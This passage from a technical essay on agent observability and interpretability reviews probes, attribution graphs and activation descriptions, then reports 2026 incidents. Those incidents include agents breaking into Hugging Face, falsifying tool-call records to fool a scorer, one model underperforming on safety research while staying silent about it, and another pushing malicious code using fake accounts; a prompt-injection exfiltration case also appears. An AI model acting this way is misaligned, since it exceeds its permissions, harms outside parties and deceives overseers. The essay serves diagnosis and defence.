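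The engineers could instead train a probe on the effect. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) did this with a version of the hint experiment on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A linear probe could recover from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer. The retailer could use replays to label a few hundred refunds by whether they depended on the outdated policy, then train a probe on those labels. The probe might then estimate whether a new refund depended on that policy without a replay. But it could rely on something that merely accompanies the cause, such as the length of the search results, and fail when the two no longer occur together.

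### Attribution graphs

A probe looks for one property that somebody chose in advance. An attribution graph traces many steps of the computation behind a single token, and can turn up steps nobody thought to look for. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

1. **Build a readable substitute.** A model's individual neurons usually respond to many unrelated things. Researchers train a replacement for the blocks of neurons in each layer, made of "features" that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
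2. **Fit it to one prompt.** They keep the original model's attention weights fixed and add error terms for everything the features miss, so that the output matches exactly.
3. **Calculate the influences.** The influence of feature s on feature t is aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activity of s and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. The influences on a feature add up to its total input.
4. **Remove the minor parts.** With the default settings, this cuts the number of nodes in the graph by a factor of ten and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.
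5. **Label the features.** People read texts that activate each feature, describe what the texts have in common, and group similar features.
6. **Test the result.** They suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues first illustrate this with a prompt for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model works out the state on the way to the answer, though the graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

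### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two groups of features that work in parallel. One group estimates the size of the answer, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "near 92". The other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. This differs from the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

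The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also computed a graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of the schoolbook method.

The explanation is correct arithmetic and would satisfy anyone who read it in a log. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain addition from explanations in its training data, but learns to add through a separate process. The model could also have learned to explain the refund separately from how it decides, since "the order is within the refund window" is what a support agent would normally write.

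The features for adding 6 and 9 are also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. They help predict the year in a journal citation, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal was founded ends in 9. When the researchers replaced them with features for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was adding.

### When the graph misses the explanation

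Lindsey and colleagues found that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are all successes, and even those explain only a small part of what the model does.

One reason is that the substitute may work differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest substitute for a small 18-layer model without correcting its errors, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. Adding error terms closes this gap for any single prompt, but the error terms are themselves unexplained. In one request for malware, disguised with odd spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also object that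 two mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every test and still differ inside. Researchers can reduce this worry by testing predictions on the original model, but they can't remove it, because they still use the substitute to choose what to change.

Attention is a bigger problem for agents because the graph keeps attention weights fixed. It can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to the token "B" in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

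The refund may well be such a case. Both policies were in the context, and a graph might trace the decision to the 60-day limit without showing why the model used it instead of the 30-day limit. The context is also about 2,900 tokens long, and unpruned graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts.

### Translating activations into words

Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first reads an activation vector h and writes a short description. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector, giving ĥ. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction accurate, which the researchers measure as

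1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the average vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing h̄ scores 0. Their systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers used the method on an agent failure that a trace would record but not explain. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Both numbers influenced the reply, but the model attended more strongly to its own earlier result. I find this the most encouraging example for people who debug agents, because the attribution graph could have contradicted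 the descriptions.

The descriptions also contain many invented details. One quoted an introduction to a poem that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for claims about the input text, because there are no known correct answers for claims about what the model was "thinking".

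Šekrst and Geld argue that accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true, because a description can identify an activation without being true of it. If the two copies consistently used "mouse" to mean rabbit, reconstruction would be just as good, but a human reader would be misled. Denamganaï tested whether descriptions help a reader choose between a true account of a conversation and close but false alternatives. On a scale where 0 is the score with shuffled evidence and 100 is perfect, a language model that read the descriptions scored 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma. With the transcript instead, it scored between 92 and 100. In the hint experiment, where a simple probe had recovered the hint's effect, the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

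Activation oracles take a question as well as an activation. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that its oracles matched or exceeded the best existing methods on model-auditing tests. An engineer could ask one whether the refund agent had treated the order as 16 days old. But the question suggests an answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their own oracles' scores by up to 10 percent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which an oracle fails to detect a particular concept.

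Descriptions take much more compute than probes. Each takes about 500 tokens to write and covers one token at one layer, so describing the whole third model call would take about 1.5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics chips. An engineer would have to pick a few tokens, such as those just before the tool call, and treat the descriptions as hypotheses.

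### Changing an activation

All of these methods are more convincing when researchers also change an activation and observe the effect. They usually add a vector v to the activation h at one point, h → h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. The prompt stays the same, so this tests the effect of a state inside the network, whereas a replay with an edited prompt tests the effect of an input.

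Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number but also contained a formula rewarding even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of one activation, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they added a random vector. The random vector serves as a control because any sufficiently large disturbance can change a model's output.

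The result shows that this state affects the choice, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it doesn't show the state is a belief about rewards, since a disposition towards even numbers might respond the same way. Interventions can also push the network into conditions that never occur naturally. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku produce synonyms instead of antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to raise the synonym features to six times their activity in a normal prompt. An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because models often compute the same thing along several parallel paths.

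For the refund, editing the prompt would answer most of the practical questions with less work. Intervening on activations is more useful when the suspected cause can't be edited in the text, such as when the agent may have settled on a refund before writing its first word of reasoning. An engineer could look for a direction in the activations at that point that predicts the refund, suppress it, and see whether the reasoning and the action both change.

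### Who can take these measurements

She can do this only if she has the model's weights or the provider does it for her. Customers of closed models generally receive text and perhaps some output probabilities, but not activations or attention weights. The studies of Claude described here all come from Anthropic or its collaborators. A customer could run the saved trace through an open model and read that model's activations, as ReCast does to locate errors. But an explanation of the open model's computation might not apply to the model that issued the refund.

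Teams that run open models have more options, and the tools are improving. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free library that runs probes inside the serving program vLLM. A probe can run as a step in generation and stop a response before the next token, or it can run in the background without delaying the response. *GateWatch* (2026) describes probes small enough to run 1,000 at once, without storing full sequences of activations. At 2 bytes per token, one probe's scores would add 0.2 MB to the record of a 100,000-token run, half the size of the text. A team could attach the highest score to the model call's span as a custom attribute.

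## Investigations of deployed agents

Investigators of a real incident usually have to rely on whatever the company recorded, and the model may no longer be available. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published detailed accounts of agents that had acted against real people and organisations. Most of these agents were being tested rather than serving customers, but they reached real systems. The investigators faced the same problem as the retailer on a much larger scale, because they could establish what the agents did but then had to work out why.

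### Failures that ordinary telemetry can explain

In day-to-day operations, a record of calls is often all an engineer needs. In an account CNCF published in August 2026, engineers describe using cost as an alarm for loops and routing errors. An engineer who opens the trace of a loop can see the agent calling the same tool repeatedly, and can cap the number of repeats without knowing why the model kept choosing that tool.

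Ordinary security alerts also helped OpenAI discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence for 2026:

- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents, which were using a shared software repository as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
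- **5 July.** After the repository crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, and testing resumed two days later with a new one.
- **11 to 13 July.** Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer.
- **19 July.** An alert reported unusual calls on OpenAI's own systems.
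- **20 July.** Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's repository server.

Matching identifiers in the two companies' records linked the agents to the break-in, much as a shared trace ID connects spans from two services. But the alert that led to this discovery was about separate activity, which according to OpenAI played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. An internal team had also seen an agent using a message board around 26 May, but the leaders of incident response hadn't grasped the significance of this, so more telemetry might not have helped. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

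### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents downloaded private datasets, which fits more than one explanation. The obvious one is that they were trying to get the answers to their test, which is how The Decoder, a news site, summarised OpenAI's first account in July.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They came from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research and spent six days at OpenAI, where they had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning text, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that some 1,200 agents had exchanged. About 700 of those agents joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scorer worked.

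The best evidence for this is that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, and one agent confirmed that the method worked. They didn't submit the flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so they could have passed by submitting them. If this account is right, the attack depended on a false belief that appears in the agents' reasoning and messages but would not appear in a list of their tool calls.

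The agents' behaviour also fits this motive. Some ended their own runs early, giving up any remaining chance to pass, so that other agents could learn what the scorer did. One of the main coordinators had agents look for a connection between Hugging Face and the programs they were meant to break into. It seemed to lose interest when they found none, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

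Wijk and colleagues then had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason each one expressed:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts at it | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
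| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons overlap too much for these counts to separate them. When limited to one main motive per agent, the model assigned the scorer to about 60 percent of agents and solutions or records to about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could seek other agents' records to learn about the scorer. They didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

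GPT-5.6 Sol did the reading. It found 97 percent of the planted errors in Zhu and Pu's full traces, but was much less reliable here. It left a large amount of data out of one draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, GPT-5.6 Sol's report didn't make clear that this was deceptive. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

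The investigators also couldn't rerun the agents, because about 95 percent of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. With access to the model, they could have restored an agent's context, added the true statement that nobody would read its transcript, and counted how often it still joined the attack. Without that experiment, the evidence for the motive consists of the agents' own statements and behaviour consistent with them.

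The investigation also did not determine why so many agents were willing to join. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, which gave agents a reason to look for a way to cheat. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate might have contributed. The investigation's agreed scope did not include testing this suggestion or the wider question of how the behaviour arose in training.

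### Agents that falsify the record

The telemetry gaps described so far come from sampling, privacy rules or fields nobody thought to add. In this incident, agents also changed what the record contained. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran.

Wijk and colleagues found such falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, after their first search for deception had missed all of them. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". All the examples they found were small, obvious tests like this one. The researchers think it unlikely that agents falsified records on a large scale without leaving a trace, because they would expect to see some intermediate attempts, but they can't rule it out.

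Vispute and Kadam propose comparing an agent's account of its actions with the tool calls that separate software intercepts. This check would work only if the agent can't reach that software. Some of these agents had broken out of their isolated environments and taken over part of the system that runs tool calls. A span that part of the system wrote would also have been false.

The reasoning text may have been the more reliable record here. A search of all the transcripts found no agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't look at their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning text.

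### Rebuilding a timeline and checking for gaps

The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, which every span contains. They had only approximate start and end times for each run, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. The investigators needed these times to establish which agent had discovered something first and which had copied it.

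They looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example because it had asked its computer for the date. If message a occurred at time tₐ and message b at time t_b, they estimated the time of any message k between them as

tₖ = tₐ + (t_b − tₐ)(k − a)/(b − a)

Suppose an agent saw that the time was 14:00 at message 100 and 14:30 at message 160. The formula would then estimate 14:10 for message 120. It spaces messages evenly in time, so one slow command can make the estimates inaccurate. OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times for comparison, and most of the estimates were accurate.

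The investigators also had to find out how much relevant activity was missing from the transcripts they received. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this set, the investigators drew random messages from the message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the set contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some from the first set, that it had chosen by a simple search for use of the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more.

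This changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. Wijk and colleagues learned of the successful falsifications only after receiving the larger set. A team with a few hundred hand-picked traces can run the same check if it has a second record, such as a payment ledger, of events that the traces should contain.

### Whether a model believed its target was simulated

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The transfers came from a cybersecurity test in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's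 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

The records showed what Mythos 5 did, and its reasoning text also contained an excuse, which was that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If that mistaken belief caused the attack, clearer information about the model's surroundings might prevent another attack, but it wouldn't help if the model would have attacked anyway.

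Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by rebuilding the scenario as a simulation and running the model in it. Mythos 5 again frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. AISI found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

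These results are good evidence that the decision did not depend on the excuse. However, the people in the replays really were simulated, so a model told they were real might have correctly disbelieved it. The direct questions partly address this problem, because the model answered that the harm would be real. But asking about harm draws attention to it, and the model may not have considered harm in the same way during the attack. Mouseli and Moayedi similarly found that a much smaller model could correctly state that a file was locked and still move it.

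The replays make one explanation less likely but do not establish another. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other providers, so the cause is probably not specific to Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes a claim that the situation is simulated. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, since a monitor that accepts them may classify a real attack as harmless.

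Newer models behaved better in this scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. Either could reduce the number of attacks in a test, so counting attacks can't show which was responsible. Researchers would have to remove the cues that reveal the test, or suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, and see whether the attacks return.

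### Searching for incidents nobody has noticed

The Hugging Face and AISI investigations began with an alert, whereas Anthropic searched its own stored transcripts to see whether similar incidents had gone unnoticed. In July 2026 it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to speed up the search, and that the agent had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, which had gone undetected since January.

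Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first checked them for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9 percent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the search. A search that catches each incident independently with probability 0.47 would still catch all four about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴), so the result doesn't firmly rule out a search that misses half of all incidents. The four cases were also alike, since they all came from tests built by the same partner. Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the wider search.

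The saved inputs suggest part of the cause. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An investigator with only the network logs would see an agent attacking a real company, and might not realise that its instructions had described the company's systems as imaginary. This explanation is still incomplete, because the AISI replays show that a model can mention a simulation in its reasoning without its decision depending on it.

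*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes more unintended actions on real websites. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website, and nobody detected and reported it for about two months. Software that checks only for errors counts a form that the website accepts as a success, just as it does the retailer's payment.

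### A failure that no single run reveals

All these investigations relied on finding and reading particular runs. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes a failure that is almost impossible to detect that way. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research into making models more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capabilities version, and it did not say that it was holding back. OpenAI's monitors, which read individual runs, mostly missed the underperformance.

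Bayes' rule shows why a single result is weak evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the model is holding back on a safety task, and then sees it fail to complete one item. It would fail 90 percent of the time if it were holding back and 84 percent if it weren't, so the probability that it is holding back rises only to 52 percent. Reading the transcript may add little, because failing at a hard task looks much the same whether or not the model could have done better.

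A comparison of rates can detect the gap, given enough data. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, a team needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent items of each kind. For 16 and 10 percent, n is about 490. Items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so in practice the number would be higher.

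Metrics were more useful than traces here because the evidence was in the average. But an ordinary dashboard would have shown only a low completion rate on hard tasks. OpenAI could interpret that rate because it had matched tasks that differed in their stated purpose. A retailer could run a similar test by sending its agent pairs of refund requests that are identical except for the customer's plea, then comparing how often the agent pays for each version.

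The comparison showed that the stated purpose affected the model's work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful outcomes.

### Cases without a comparison group

A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible, but estimating how often it happens is much harder. The Hugging Face investigation showed that tool results in an agent's transcript may not be genuine. Nine of 43 runs is a rate of 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent. That rate comes from one model in one test with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off, so it can't be applied to a support agent with four tools.

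The companies also influence what the public learns. OpenAI set the dates for Wijk and colleagues' investigation, agreed its seven questions with them, and could remove any non-public information from their report. But it also invited them back twice and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from admitting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Incidents that a company doesn't detect or doesn't disclose never enter the literature.

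Even a complete record of one incident usually lacks a comparison group. The table of motives covers only agents that joined the attack. If agents that stayed out were just as interested in the scorer, that interest wouldn't explain why the others joined. Wijk and colleagues report that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined, which leaves at most about 50 that didn't. At least one of the agents that stayed out did so because it judged the activity to be malicious. Comparing the contexts of these agents with those of similar agents that joined might reveal more about why agents joined than another hundred transcripts of attackers would.

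According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Such a log would reduce the selection problem, but investigators would also need equally detailed records of uneventful runs of the same agents on the same tasks to learn what distinguishes the runs that go wrong.

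## Proposed records of agent decisions

An investigator can compare a harmful run with ordinary ones only if someone decided in advance what to record for every run. *A Taxonomy of AgentOps for Enabling Observability of Foundation Model based Agents* (Dong et al., 2024) was an early attempt to classify what developers should trace. According to *AgentTrace*, the taxonomy has separate spans for reasoning, planning, workflows, tasks, tools and model calls.

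Later designs also record the evidence, authority and reasons behind an action. They differ most in who writes these fields. A tool call copied by a program is much better evidence than an agent's description of its own reasons, even if both are in the same database.

### What four designs record

AgentTrace is a Python logging package by AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (not the root-cause method of the same name). It sorts records into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers calls to the agent's own functions, with their duration and a summary of the arguments and result. The contextual surface covers requests to databases, websites and files, which OpenTelemetry's automatic instrumentation can already capture. The cognitive surface covers prompts, outputs and any reasoning, plans or confidence estimates that the software can find from markers in the text. All three share a time format,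 a trace ID and a span ID, so a reader can match their records.

Software writes every AgentTrace record, but the reasons on the cognitive surface are still the model's own words, and AgentTrace can extract little if the provider withholds them. The package also removes the reasoning from the output before returning the rest to the agent's program. If that program normally keeps reasoning in the context, turning on logging could change what the agent does next. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal describe the overhead as low but report no measurements or experiments.

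The second design builds on W3C PROV, a 2013 web standard for describing where data came from. PROV has three basic classes: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). Standard relations such as `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` connect them. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds classes for AI agents, tool runs, model calls, prompts and responses. In the refund run, such a graph could record that the payment `wasInformedBy` the third model call, which `used` a prompt containing both policies. OpenTelemetry's parent IDs don't record the link between the payment and the model call.

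An engineer can trace the graph backwards from the payment to the outdated policy, then forwards from the policy to every other refund whose prompt contained it. The retailer needs a list of those refunds once it knows the policy is a problem. But `used` means only that the text was in the prompt.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated five such queries on an imitation of a 3D-printing workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In it, GPT-4o chooses a control setting for each layer, and each choice feeds into the next. One query, for the reasoning behind a decision, returns the options given to the model and the response it wrote. They give no figures for accuracy or overhead.

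The Agent Execution Record (AER) that Vispute and Kadam propose goes furthest in recording reasons. It consists of five files:

- **Envelope:** the model and prompt versions, the passages that entered the agent's context, and the chain of people and systems that authorised the run.
- **Plans:** each version of the plan, why the agent changed it, and which step prompted the change.
- **Steps:** the tool calls, with the agent's intent, observation and inference for each step.
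- **Verdict:** the conclusion, a confidence score, the steps that support it and the explanations the agent rejected.
- **Metadata:** duration, cost and the result of an independent check.

In one example, an agent investigating a database failure takes four steps. The first shows that the database's address works, and the other three lead to a machine that ran out of memory. The agent's verdict cites only those three, while an ordinary trace would list all four without distinguishing them. With thousands of such records, a team could check how often experts disagree with the agent when its confidence is below 0.7. But the agent decides which steps to cite, so this "evidence chain" is its own account of what mattered.

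*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that would let an auditor reconstruct a trade without relying on the agent's account. The record links spans, events, snapshots of the agent's state and evidence through relations such as `derived_from` and `uses_context`. In a fictional example, an agent reads an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. Four days later it orders 1,000 shares. The record links the order to the belief and the belief to the headline. It includes the agent's stated rationale, which is the only field that relies on the agent's own account. It also includes the model version, a check against the trading limit, a manager's approval and the broker's confirmation that only 800 shares were traded.

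| Design | What it adds to a trace | Who supplies it | How its makers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrace | Reasoning text and outside requests in one format | Logging software, which copies the model's words | No experiment |
| PROV-AGENT | Links between data, prompts, model calls and tool runs | Logging software | Five example queries on an imitation workflow |
| Agent Execution Record | Intent, observation, inference, plans, evidence and authority | The agent writes the reasons; other software checks the tool calls | An early deployment and a storage estimate; evaluation still planned |
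| Trading-agent record | Inputs, beliefs, approvals, outside confirmation and replays | Systems outside the agent, except for the rationale | One fictional trade |

None of these designs comes with an experiment in which people found the causes of agents' decisions more accurately with the new record than with an ordinary trace.

### Capturing actions without the agent's account

Vispute and Kadam partly make up for the AER's reliance on self-report by capturing tool calls separately. A wrapper around each MCP server logs every request and response. A trap in the command shell logs each command before it runs. Another program watches for files that the agent creates, changes or deletes. The agent can read these logs but not alter them.

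After the run, another program compares the logs with the agent's record. It looks for calls the agent left out, calls it invented, and calls recorded with a different tool or different inputs. The resulting fidelity score, between 0 and 1, combines the coverage of MCP calls and shell commands with the rates of matching tools, fabricated calls and hidden calls. Vispute and Kadam don't say how to weight these components. They also list no separate rate for mismatched inputs, so it isn't clear how much the score would fall for an error like their agent's search of the wrong region.

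If the refund agent recorded an order lookup, a policy search and a payment with the right arguments, its account would match the logs exactly and get a perfect score, whatever reason it gave for paying.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, capture more from outside the agent's program. They use eBPF, which lets engineers run small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's kernel when chosen events occur. AgentSight works in four steps:

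1. Probes on encryption libraries such as OpenSSL copy the text sent to and from the model, before encryption or after decryption.
2. Other probes record when the agent, or any program it started, launches a process, opens a file or makes a network connection.
3. Software links each model response to later events. It uses the family tree of processes, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and matches between the response and the event, such as the same filename or web address.
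4. A second language model reads the combined record and looks for suspicious behaviour.

AgentSight can record actions that an agent framework would miss. A framework might log only that the agent ran a script, while AgentSight also records the files the script opened. It also captures the text the program sent to the model, which would help if the ordinary instrumentation had shortened it.

Zheng and colleagues measured the overhead by running the coding agent Claude Code three times with AgentSight and three times without it on each of three tasks:

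| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9 percent, but an agent's running time varies between attempts, and three runs per condition are too few for a precise estimate.

The AgentSight paper reports three case studies. In the first, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model recognised the attack. In the other two, AgentSight identified an agent that kept repeating a faulty search and found that six coding agents were delaying one another by locking files. These cases show that the method can work, but they don't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

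Zheng and colleagues call the captured model traffic an "intent stream" and describe its links to system events as causal, but both terms are too strong. The traffic contains what the model read and wrote, which may or may not reveal its intent. A matching filename is good evidence that a response led to a file operation, but it doesn't explain why the model chose that file. In the refund run, AgentSight could confirm the exact prompt, the requested payment and the connection to the payment service, but its records would be the same whether the agent had followed the old policy or given in to the plea.

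Independent capture also has to be out of the agent's reach. In the Hugging Face incident, the agent could reach the system that ran tool calls.

### How far to trust each field

Readers of a mixed record need to know where each entry came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, the June 2026 survey of evidence tracing, labels each recorded relation by origin: instrumented if software captured it, inferred if a person or model judged it afterwards, and declared if the agent asserted it. Ren and colleagues similarly use the labels observed, inferred and declared.

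The survey's "inferred" covers both another model's opinion about why the agent paid and the result of 60 controlled replays, which differ greatly in strength. A record of decisions therefore needs four labels:

- **Observed:** software outside the model captured it.
- **Self-reported:** the model or agent stated it.
- **Inferred:** a person, program or other model judged it from the record.
- **Tested by intervention:** someone changed one thing, ran the agent again and measured the difference.

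Repeating a decision without changing anything doesn't qualify for the last label. The complete record in Ren and colleagues' example includes a replay on identical inputs, which shows how consistently the agent places the order. To find out whether the order depended on the headline, someone would have to remove the headline, as Ren and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper.

The survey also separates a field's origin from its assurance, meaning its protection against later changes. An agent's explanation can be wrong even if a company can prove that nobody has edited it since it was recorded. None of the agent system descriptions the survey reviewed established that traces were tamper-evident.

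No system in the survey's comparison explains how evidence, tools, memory and messages together shaped an agent's action. None of the 25 entries in its benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence to outcome, or scores whether a record helps anyone repair the damage. The survey covers 71 works selected by following citations, so it may have missed a suitable system.

Ren and colleagues found a similar gap in research on trading agents. They looked for five elements in each study: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from the order to its intent, the model's version and configuration, and human intervention. The most that any study recorded was three. One person classified the studies, often from summaries instead of full papers, so the exact counts are provisional.

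Based on these distinctions, the survey recommends logging every step rather than every token, because a token-level log is larger but still doesn't show what a decision depended on. It recommends spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on people who use fixed rules to judge whether the evidence supports a claim.

### A complete record of the refund

The table below shows a decision record for the refund run, with invented values. Fields that begin with `gen_ai.` already exist in the OpenTelemetry conventions, but the retailer would have to define the custom ones.

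| Field | Refund run | Label | How it could travel in OpenTelemetry |
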